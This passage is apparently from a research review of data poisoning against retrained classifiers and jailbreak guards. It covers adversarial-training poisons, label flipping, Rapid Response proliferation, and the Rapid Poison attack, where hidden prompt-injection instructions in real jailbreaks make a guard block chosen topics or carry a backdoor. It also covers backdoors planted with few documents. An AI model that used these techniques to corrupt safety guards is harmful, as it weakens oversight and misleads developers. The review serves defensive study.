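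The 2022 attack is harder to notice because it used the same limit as the defender and raised clean accuracy by six points. A developer who tested the new classifier only on ordinary images would think retraining had gone well. The 2021 guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover robustness. The attack had the same effect on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where clean accuracy rose from 56% to 62% and robust accuracy fell from 28% to 22%.

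### Why strengthened patterns mislead the learner

Tao and colleagues explain their attack with a simplified statistical model. Each example has a label *y*, which is 1 or −1, one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

strong feature ~ N(*y*, σ²), each weak feature ~ N(η*y*, σ²)

The strong feature is normally distributed around *y* with standard deviation σ, and each weak one around η*y*, where η is much smaller than 1. The most accurate classifier for clean data adds up all the features, weighting the strong one by 1 and each weak one by η. A robust classifier uses only the strong feature.

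For example, suppose η is 0.01, σ is 0.3, *d* is 30,000, and an attacker can shift each feature by *ε* = 0.02. For examples with the label 1, the attacker moves the average of the weak features from 0.01 to −0.01, so they point to the wrong label. The first classifier is then right less than 0.1% of the time, and the robust classifier more than 99.9%.

Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 normally produces the robust classifier, because the weak features average only 0.01 and a shift of 0.02 can make them indicate the wrong class. A poisoner can prevent this by adding 0.02 to each weak feature in the training data, which raises the average to 0.03. The worst shift during training then lowers the average only to 0.01, so the weak features still look useful and training produces the fragile classifier. In use, the features average 0.01 again, so a shift of 0.02 can fool the classifier.

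With a training limit of *ε* + η (0.03 in this example), the worst shift cancels the weak features, so the learner does not use them. Fowl and colleagues' poison corresponds to a shift in the opposite direction, from 0.01 to −0.01, and a limit of 0.02 is enough to neutralise it. This may explain why adversarial training works well against that poison.

Real images don't follow this simple model, but Tao and colleagues also prove that a training limit of 2*ε* is enough for any data. A poisoner can move an image by *ε*, and somebody attacking the finished model can move the original by *ε* in the opposite direction, so the two versions are at most 2*ε* apart. As with the 2021 guarantee, the model must still achieve a low worst-case loss at the larger limit. In practice, the researchers recommend a limit of about 1.5 to 1.75 times *ε*. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 14/255 restored robust accuracy,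 but clean accuracy was about two points lower than the unpoisoned classifier's. The developer has to know or guess the attacker's limit, and trying several limits is slow because each requires another round of adversarial training.

Wen and colleagues (2023) challenged the belief that poison does little harm when the defender's limit is at least as large as the attacker's. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes their method, which makes images from different classes share features. One version pushes each image away from the centre of its class in the model's internal representation, and a second pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. This result is consistent with the 2021 inequality, which guarantees good clean accuracy only if the model achieves a low worst-case loss, and that may be impossible if the classes overlap enough.

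These results date from 2021 to 2023 and come mostly from small networks and small images. Their percentages are poor estimates for current systems, but the inequality and its conditions don't depend on model size.

### When the labels are wrong

Later work has tested the condition that labels must be correct. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) found that conventional adversarial training doesn't protect adequately against an attacker who changes labels. It trains the model on the worst change to each input but treats the given label as correct, so it may reinforce a wrong one. Košťál and Jureček's malware experiment showed how damaging this can be.

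Bal and colleagues propose simulating wrong labels during training. Their method uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a limited number of training examples. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the examples that most influence the boundary and flips the labels of a few of them at random. The model then takes a small training step on the altered labels. Over many rounds, it should come to depend less on any individual label.

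The method reportedly stayed more accurate than the alternatives as the number of poisoned labels grew, including in a test with RoBERTa, a language model, on film reviews. It could suit retraining loops that take labels from users or other classifiers. But it addresses poisoned labels rather than the altered images described above, so neither defence replaces the other.

### How much of the training set the attacker controls

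The large drops in accuracy reported by Fowl, by Wang and by Tao and their colleagues all assume that the attacker altered every training image. This assumption suits the purpose for which many researchers developed such perturbations, which is to let people or companies publish images that others can't use for training. Few retraining loops give an attacker that much control. The same researchers also mixed altered and clean images:

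| Share of training images altered | Fowl's poison: clean accuracy after ordinary training | Inducing noise: robust accuracy after adversarial training | Strengthened patterns: robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| 20% | 93.7% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| 80% | 88.2% | 37.9% | 43.7% |
| 100% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 37.6% |

The attacker did almost no damage by altering a fifth of the images. When the attacker altered 80%, a classifier trained on only the remaining clean images did slightly worse than one trained on the full set in all three experiments, so most of the loss came from having fewer clean images. These particular attacks therefore pose little risk to a developer who adds stored adversarial images to a much larger clean collection.

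The results differ if the attacker controls all the examples of one class. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. The classifier's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. A retraining loop could be similarly vulnerable when a new kind of attack appears and one person has supplied nearly all the known examples. The classifier might then learn the planted patterns and miss later attacks that lack them. None of these studies tested that case, but Newsome, Karp and Song misled worm detectors in much the same way.

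An attacker who only wants one image misclassified needs far less control. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching in 900 attacks on photographs of planes, altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images each time. The average success rate was 79%, but it varied greatly with the photograph and the wrong class the attacker wanted. In 59% of the attacks, the poison worked every time the researchers trained a new classifier, while in 17% it worked less than 40% of the time. The easiest targets were usually photographs that a model trained on clean data had classified inconsistently during training.

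These attackers knew the training data, the type of network and the training procedure, and Xu and colleagues note that such attacks work much less well when the attacker has to guess them. They also trained the classifiers in the ordinary way, so their results don't show whether Geiping and colleagues' defence would have stopped the attacks. Gradient matching never succeeded against that defence in 20 trials, but that would be fairly likely even if its true success rate were 10%. The trials also used random targets, whereas a real attacker who could choose the target would pick an easy one.

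## Jailbreak detectors retrained on caught attacks

In most of the image experiments, the attacker altered a large share of a fixed collection. A developer can retrain a jailbreak detector from only a handful of caught prompts, by using a language model to write more like them. Peng and colleagues built their method, Rapid Response, around this step, and their results give developers a reason to use it. But the language model reads the attacker's prompts, so the attacker can try to manipulate it as well as the detector.

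### From one caught jailbreak to a new detector

In Rapid Response, a language model (the proliferation model) writes variants of each caught jailbreak. The developer then fine-tunes the guard, which screens incoming prompts, on these variants.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of jailbreak. In one, PAIR, an attacking language model rewrites a prompt until the chatbot complies. Crescendo steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns, and Cipher encodes the harmful request. For each kind, the researchers also prepared a variant that the guard never saw in training. The Cipher training examples, for instance, used ASCII codes or a simple letter-shifting cipher, while the unseen ones used Morse code.

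The 99.6% (more than 240-fold) reduction reported earlier was for attacks of a familiar type. Against the unfamiliar variants, training on one caught example of each kind still cut the success rate more than 15-fold. Both figures are averages over three chatbots, including GPT-4o. An attacker who modifies a caught jailbreak therefore recovers only a little of its effectiveness.

Proliferation accounts for a large part of this. When the researchers trained the guard only on copies of the caught jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar types. Training it on the maximum number of variants lowered the rate to about 1.3%. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples. Using the strongest proliferation model instead of the weakest also reduced the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement across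 the models in between was uneven.

In one of the four weaker methods, a language model writes regular expressions (patterns that match certain strings of text) to block the caught jailbreaks and their variants. This method has an advantage if the data may be poisoned, because a person can read a pattern and work out what it would block, which is hardly possible with the parameters of a fine-tuned guard. With one example of each kind of attack, the patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they worked much less well than the fine-tuned guard against unfamiliar ones.

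The fine-tuned guard refused few additional harmless queries. However, Peng and colleagues took the harmless queries for both training and testing from WildChat. They note that the original guard had probably not trained on WildChat, so fine-tuning may partly have taught it what WildChat queries look like. Its false positive rate on other kinds of harmless text could be higher.

Rapid Response also can't prevent the first harmful answers. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best when the developer notices new jailbreaks early and a single failure does little damage. They warn that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks to exploit it, and their benchmark didn't cover such attacks.

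### Retraining every week on the detector's own labels

The benchmark doesn't show what happens when a developer retrains repeatedly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from WildChat, dated from February to December 2023. The researchers first examined 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic answers from a chatbot, and found 54 jailbreaks among them. A collection of supposedly harmless queries can therefore contain mislabelled attacks even if nobody planted them.

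The dates of most of the jailbreaks are simulated. About 3,000 jailbreaks are based on only 76 texts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten texts at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing support, and inserted a different harmful request into each. The other 900 jailbreaks came mainly from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The dates reflect real changes in popularity, but the collection isn't a record of one company's traffic.

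A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week in two ways. In one, the new prompts had correct labels, as if people had checked them all. In the other, called self-labelling, the current detector labelled the week's prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as though they were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed:

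| Labelled data at the start | False positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

When the detector started with a month of labelled data, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones, which saves nearly all the cost of labelling. The researchers think this worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so most new ones were similar enough to old ones for the current version to recognise them.

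With only a week of labelled data, self-labelling was much worse than retraining on correct labels, and at a false positive rate of 1% it was worse than not retraining at all. The detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly raised the share of missed jailbreaks from 2.7% to 4.4% at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Even with a month of labels, a smaller model missed 5.4% of jailbreaks when it trained on its own labels, compared with 0.3% when it trained on correct ones. Self-labelling seems to be safe only for a detector that already labels almost everything correctly.

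When a self-labelling detector misses a jailbreak, the prompt enters the training set as harmless, and the next version learns to let similar prompts through. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that search for text that makes a model comply. Neither attack was in the detector's training data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG. The researchers didn't retrain on these prompts, but self-labelling would have stored roughly nine out of ten as harmless.

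They also assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. An attacker who did could find a jailbreak it misses and send many copies. The collection contains about 540 prompts per week, so 50 copies sent in the twentieth week, all labelled harmless, would make up about 0.5% of the data gathered by then. The same share of mislabelled files ruined one of Košťál and Jureček's malware classifiers, although a jailbreak detector might react differently.

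One remedy is to get labels from a method that doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, tests a prompt's effects. If a chatbot's answer was harmful, a language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a test model. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

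Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main collection, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers think this rate may be too high for automatic retraining and suggest that analysts review the prompts it flags. A person would then see new kinds of attack before the detector trained on them.

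### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Anthropic described its plans for Rapid Response in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3, are meant to stop people from using a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include guards that check prompts and answers, at first only for biological weapons.

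According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company ranks new jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its guards against them within days to weeks. It names proliferation as one way to do this, citing Peng and colleagues. It finds jailbreaks by monitoring conversations, paying researchers who report them, and having contractors watch forums and black markets. The researchers must apply for an invitation, but almost anyone can send a prompt to a chatbot or post one on a forum, so an attacker has some chance of getting a prompt noticed.

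Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test using about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. The company split the prompts by date, and training on variants of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than Peng and colleagues' benchmark because the later prompts came from people who were still trying new approaches. But all the prompts came from the same research project, so the two halves were probably more alike than attacks from different years would be.

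Building the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. In its safety argument, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work on most dangerous questions to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, partly because it could respond quickly.

In the test, the false positive rate also rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic thinks the guard had begun to block more general biology, and that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data could probably fix this. Nobody had tried to cause these false alarms, but if an attacker did, the developer might mistake a similar rise for a normal side effect of retraining.

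These documents confirm that Anthropic plans to use proliferation and has tested it. They don't report how often Anthropic has retrained a deployed guard this way, or what share of the training data outsiders supplied.

As described earlier, OpenAI trains its browser agent to resist prompt injections that its own automated attacker finds, a process it calls a "rapid response loop". Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed such loops among the company's main investments in making the agent trustworthy. Outsiders have less opportunity to plant text in this training data, but they would have more if a language model read their attacks in order to imitate them.

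### Harmless text stored as an attack

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed how an attacker could exploit that kind of reading. Their attacker can only submit jailbreaks that work, and can't change any labels or harmless queries. The SpamBayes attacker was similarly constrained, since everything they sent entered the training set as spam.

The attacker adds hidden instructions to a genuine jailbreak. The proliferation model follows them and writes harmless text of the attacker's choosing, such as exam questions about law. The system treats everything the proliferation model writes as an attack, so it stores the harmless text as unsafe. A guard trained on enough of this text starts to block legal questions.

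This differs from clean-label poisoning because the developer's own system turns a correctly labelled jailbreak into mislabelled training examples. Checking the submitted prompts for false reports won't help, because each one is a real jailbreak. When Huang and colleagues checked them with a language model, it classified 97% of the poisoned prompts as harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary PAIR prompts. As with the poisoned agent recordings, a prompt injection aimed at one model ends up in the training data of another.

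The researchers started from 900 stored jailbreaks, 300 each of PAIR, Crescendo and Cipher. The proliferation model wrote 1,000 variants of each kind. With 3,000 harmless queries from WildChat, this made a training set of 6,000 examples. The attacker poisoned 18 of the PAIR prompts. Each stored prompt led to 3.3 variants on average, so the 18 produced about 60 training examples:

| What is counted | Total | From the attacker | Share |
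|---|---|---|---|
| Stored PAIR prompts | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| All stored jailbreaks | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Examples labelled unsafe | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| All training examples | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |

Huang and colleagues use the last figure as the poisoning rate. It is an upper limit because the proliferation model sometimes did not follow the hidden instructions.

They also write that a single crafted prompt can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their experiments a prompt led to only three or four. Hundreds would be possible if the developer had caught very few jailbreaks of one kind, as in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, where the proliferation model made up to 1,000 attempts from one example. An attacker who supplied the first known example of a new jailbreak might then control nearly all the training data about it. This case would be worth testing, because a fast response is most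 valuable when a jailbreak is new.

Huang lists affiliations with Princeton and Anthropic, but the team attacked a reconstruction, not a production system. They used the jailbreaks published with Rapid Response, Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the guard, and Google's Gemini models to write jailbreak variants. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to write them. Before publication, the researchers disclosed their findings to those they thought might be directly affected.

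### False alarms by format, subject and name

With clean training data, the guard flagged almost none of the harmless exam questions used in most of these tests. The next table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| What the attacker targeted | Targeted queries flagged | Other queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23%, depending on the format |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | 0.1% to 8%, depending on the format |
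| Questions in plain text | 91% | 0% to 2%, depending on the format |
| One academic subject (average of five attacks) | 78% | 4.7% on average in other subjects |
| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 95% to 98% | Up to 19% of those that mention Claude |

The attacks on a format also worked on questions from a collection the attacker hadn't used, so the guard had learned to block the format itself. When the attacker targeted a subject, the guard flagged 98% of questions about professional law and 96% about econometrics, but only 47% about high-school biology. The attack on econometrics also caused false alarms in related subjects.

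An attacker could target the name of a competitor's product to stop a chatbot from discussing it. The attack's precision depends partly on the training settings, which the attacker doesn't control. With smaller training batches, attacks on the names Claude and Gemini caused the guard to flag more than 97% of the targeted queries, but also 30% to 56% of queries about rival chatbots, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

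Attacks on general queries were less effective. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the guard flagged 39% to 50% of ordinary harmless queries, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% after clean training. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 88% at a poisoning rate of 1%, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Even the lower figures would make a guard unusable. Raising the threshold for blocking a prompt would reduce false alarms but let more jailbreaks through.

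A narrow attack is harder to notice. In the attacks on names, the guard flagged less than 1% of ordinary WildChat queries. If one query in 1,000 mentions the targeted product, blocking all of those queries would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Keeping that rate constant, as Peng and colleagues do, might even hide the problem by making the guard slightly more lenient on other queries. A release test would miss the problem unless it included harmless queries about that product.

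Huang and colleagues also tried attacking names without hidden instructions, for example by working the name into an ordinary jailbreak. This resembles the earlier example of the planted remark about a nursing exam, in which every training example really is a jailbreak. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the guard flagged between 6% and 9.5% of harmless queries that mentioned the name. The effect is much weaker than with hidden instructions, so most of the danger comes from the attacker's influence over the proliferation model.

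Under the same constraints, the researchers could also plant a backdoor that made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests.

### Screening the stored prompts

Huang and colleagues first tested a defence in which a language model inspects each stored jailbreak for hidden instructions before proliferation. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean PAIR prompts and missed 10.3% of poisoned prompts across seven types. It missed 24.1% of the hardest type to detect, which targeted coding tasks.

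Applied to the 882 clean and 18 poisoned prompts in the main experiments, these rates give:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean jailbreaks | 34 | 848 | 882 |
| Poisoned jailbreaks | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 50 | 850 | 900 |

The calculation assumes that the screening model does as well on clean Crescendo and Cipher prompts as it did on PAIR. The model might wrongly flag the encoded text in Cipher prompts, so the true number of false flags could be higher.

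If the developer discarded all 50 flagged prompts, the two remaining poisoned prompts would produce about seven training examples, or 0.1% of the training set. That is far less than the 1% used in the experiments, but the researchers didn't measure how many false alarms it would cause. With the type of poisoned prompt that is hardest to detect, about four would get through.

Losing 34 clean jailbreaks out of 882 should do little harm when the developer has hundreds of each kind. The screening model could do much more harm by flagging the only example of a new jailbreak that the developer has caught. Even clean jailbreaks can look like prompt injections, because they often contain instructions that try to change a model's behaviour.

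A person could instead review the 50 flagged prompts, which would take about four hours at five minutes each. That is longer than Anthropic needed to build and evaluate a new guard, but much shorter than the days that deployment might take. The reviewer would still not see the two poisoned prompts that the screening model had passed.

Huang and colleagues also considered removing only the hidden instructions from a prompt, but this worked badly. Of the poisoned prompts it detected, the screening model deleted 35% entirely and left parts of the attacker's text in 56%. Discarding a suspicious prompt therefore seems safer than cleaning it, unless it is the only example of its kind.

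### Hardening the proliferation model

The second defence replaces the proliferation model with one trained to resist prompt injection. Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on professional law using SecAlign, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. SecAlign did not follow the hidden instructions, and the share of harmless legal questions that the guard flagged fell from 98% to 0%.

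The result is impressive, but it comes from one target and one fixed style of attack. The researchers wrote their hidden instructions by hand and didn't adapt them to SecAlign. They warn that an adaptive attacker, who keeps changing the instructions until they work, could do much better, and they cite several papers in which researchers broke SecAlign and various injection detectors in other settings. The screening model's 10.3% miss rate could also rise considerably once attackers practise against it.

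How easily an attacker could adapt would depend on what they can observe. They can't normally see which variants the proliferation model writes, but they could find out whether an attack had worked by sending harmless queries to the new guard. They would then have to wait for the next retraining to try again. If the developer used a public model for proliferation, the attacker could practise on a copy without waiting. Huang and colleagues didn't test either situation.

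The researchers mention another possible defence, which is to check the proliferation model's output. In the attacks that cause false alarms, this model writes harmless text instead of jailbreaks. A second model could read each variant and discard it if it doesn't ask for anything harmful. The researchers worry that such a filter would remove unusual but genuine attacks. It might remove about a tenth of them, since the researchers' own check classed 10% of ordinary PAIR prompts as harmless. That loss seems acceptable because the developer can generate more variants, as long as the filter doesn't systematically remove one kind of jailbreak.

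### Speed, generalisation and resistance to poisoning

Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid response system can't adapt quickly to new attacks, generalise well enough to keep the guard useful, and resist manipulated training data all at once. They assert this in a closing statement on the paper's impact, without a proof or an experiment measuring how improving one affects the others. They did show that the version they reconstructed, which had no defence against prompt injection, is easy to poison.

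Their test of SecAlign provides some evidence against the claim. Using SecAlign as the proliferation model stopped the attack completely, and it needn't slow the response because it adds no step to the process. It is still unclear whether a guard trained on SecAlign's variants generalises as well. Huang and colleagues expect a specialised paraphrasing model to be worse at proliferation than a leading general-purpose model, but Peng and colleagues got their 240-fold reduction with a Llama model of the same size as SecAlign. Rerunning Peng and colleagues' benchmark with SecAlign would show whether hardening the proliferation model makes the guard generalise less well.

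The claim is more convincing as a description of the choices developers face. Training on many variants of a few examples makes the guard generalise better but also gives each stored prompt more influence. Human review catches some poisoned prompts but takes hours. Waiting until several unrelated people have sent the same kind of jailbreak would make it harder for one person to control the data, but the jailbreak would keep working in the meantime. These measures have drawbacks, but none of the experiments shows that the drawbacks must be large.

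Huang and colleagues also believe that automated methods will be able to find hidden instructions that hijack any proliferation model. If they are right, hardening the model will only delay attackers. Developers would then need safeguards that still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions, such as checking its output or limiting how many training examples can come from one stored prompt.

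The results are harder to apply to a production system. Anthropic trains its guards largely on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited uses. The total may be much larger than 6,000, which would make 60 poisoned examples a smaller share of the training set. The company also ranks jailbreaks by severity before responding, so an attacker might need 18 prompts that each look serious enough to deserve attention. If all 18 contained similar hidden instructions, anyone who read several would probably notice.

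## How many poisoned examples are needed and how long their effect lasts

A production guard may train on far more data than the one that Huang and colleagues misled with 18 poisoned prompts. The extra data would protect it if the attack's effect depended on the poisoned examples' share of the training set, but would help very little if the effect depended on their number. For backdoors in language models, most of the evidence suggests that the effect depends on the number.

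### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* in 2025. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each setup, 72 in all.

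Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

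The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had required the same share of the training text at both sizes, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Doubling or halving the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference, so the result isn't just due to larger models learning more from each example.

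The researchers then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

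### More data of the wrong kind

Fine-tuning is closer to what happens in a retraining loop. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the training set. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

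They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, where *n* is the size of the training set and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

According to this formula, a training set 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula is rough, since it gives 32 to 37 as the number needed for an 80% success rate, fewer than the tests required. The researchers also warn that other formulas might fit about as well.

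The Llama experiment shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but it didn't test the effect of adding thousands more refusals. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one clean example in which the model refused a harmful question that lacked the trigger. All the other data consisted of harmless instructions, so half the examples about harmful requests were poisoned, however large the training set was.

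The amount of clean data that contradicts the poison may matter most. In the spam filter SpamBayes, rare words were the easiest to poison because little clean data contradicted the false association. Ordinary training text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor. If this is right, adding harmless queries that resemble the stored attacks would protect a jailbreak detector much more than adding a million queries about other subjects.

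The 250-document result is a poor guide to other attacks. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and models much smaller than today's leading ones. They put the documents straight into the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could get 250 documents past a developer's filters. They also didn't show that the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

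### Why the number varies

Poisoned examples are less effective when they are correctly labelled. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, aiming to make them classify as positive any text that mentioned James Bond. With 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples, the models misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him. With correctly labelled ones, they misclassified 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. The correctly labelled examples were positive texts that mentioned the name repeatedly but that a model would tend to classify as negative.

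Using more varied examples can also make poisoning more effective. In another attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at any task when the input contained the trigger phrase. They always used 756 poisoned examples but varied how many training tasks the examples came from. When the examples came from two tasks, adding the phrase lowered the model's score by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. When they came from 36 tasks, the score fell by 43 to 46 points. Proliferation could help an attacker by supplying this variety.

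The developer's training settings can also change how many poisoned examples are needed. When Souly and colleagues increased the learning rate (the size of each update) 16-fold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Wan and colleagues found that models learned their ordinary tasks before they learned the poison. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the success of the James Bond attack from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. A developer would have to accept that loss of accuracy at every update without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the data.

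Using a larger model usually doesn't protect against poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) that larger models were more susceptible in most of the model families they tested, though Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the James Bond attack worked better on larger models, but the attack on all tasks lowered performance by 25 points in the largest model and 37 in the smallest.

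Even with the same model and number of poisoned examples, some targets are much easier to attack than others, as Xu and colleagues found in their image experiments. They propose predicting which targets are easy from how a model trains on clean data, so that defenders can protect those first.

### Moving a detector step by step

A backdoor attack needs enough poisoned examples in one training run, but an attacker can also shift a detector slightly at each retraining. Consider again the simple detector that accepts any point within a radius *r* of the mean of its *n* training points. When the attacker adds a point at the edge of the accepted region, the detector has *n* + 1 points, so the mean moves towards the new point by *r*/(*n* + 1). The next point, placed at the new edge, moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2). After *i* points, the mean has moved by

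*r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≈ *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Each poisoned point has less effect than the one before because the detector keeps all its old data. This is why a shift of *D* radii takes *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, as given earlier, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006).

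A detector that never forgets also adapts slowly when normal traffic changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that forget. In the simplest version, every new point has a fixed weight of 1/*n*, so each attack point moves the mean by *r*/*n*, and a shift of *D* radii takes only *D* × *n* points. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the attacker needs about:

| Distance to move the mean | Detector keeps all data | New points have a fixed weight |
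|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 200 points | 180 points |
| 1 radius | 1,700 points | 1,000 points |
| 3 radii | 19,000 points | 3,000 points |
| 5 radii | 147,000 points | 5,000 points |

Dropping a random old point for each new one gives the same average result. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point most similar to the new one, which should preserve more of the original variety. The attack still advanced at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data it could advance even faster.

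An attacker benefits much more from a model that discards old data when the target is far from normal traffic. But in Kloft and Laskov's tests on recorded web requests, 20 types of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At that distance, the attacker would need only a few more poisoned points if the model kept all its old data. Keeping old data is therefore a good defence against drastic changes but a weak one against small changes, which may be all an attacker needs.

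### When honest data pushes back

These figures assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Honest data makes the task much harder. Suppose the attacker supplies a share *v* of the new points, and the honest ones are centred on the original mean. Once the mean has moved by *D* radii, each attack point pushes it a further 1/*n* radii, and each honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when

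*v* = (1 − *v*) × *D*, or *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*)

With 5% of the new points, the attacker can't move the mean by more than about 0.05 radii on average, however long they continue. Moving it by three radii would take 75% of the points. The attacker's share of the points matters here because every honest point directly counteracts the poison.

Kloft and Laskov calculated that the 20 attacks would require between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated an attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Supplying that much traffic to a busy website could be very expensive. In a collection of caught attacks, however, only other people's attacks can offset the attacker's, and there may be few of those when an attack is new.

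The limit also depends on the detector continuing to accept honest points. As the accepted region moves, some honest points fall outside it, and the detector stops learning from them. After a shift of three radii, it would reject all the original traffic and couldn't recover by itself. Kloft and Laskov propose that the detector stop learning and return to a safe version when its false positive rate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic could move the mean by at most about 0.06 radii on average. To measure the rate reliably, a developer could hold new data back, perhaps for a day, before training on it.

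### Further training on clean data

Clean training can weaken a backdoor, but it may take a long time. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia with a backdoor that made it switch languages, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, and how quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, it took about 100,000 clean examples to reduce the attack's success to nearly zero.

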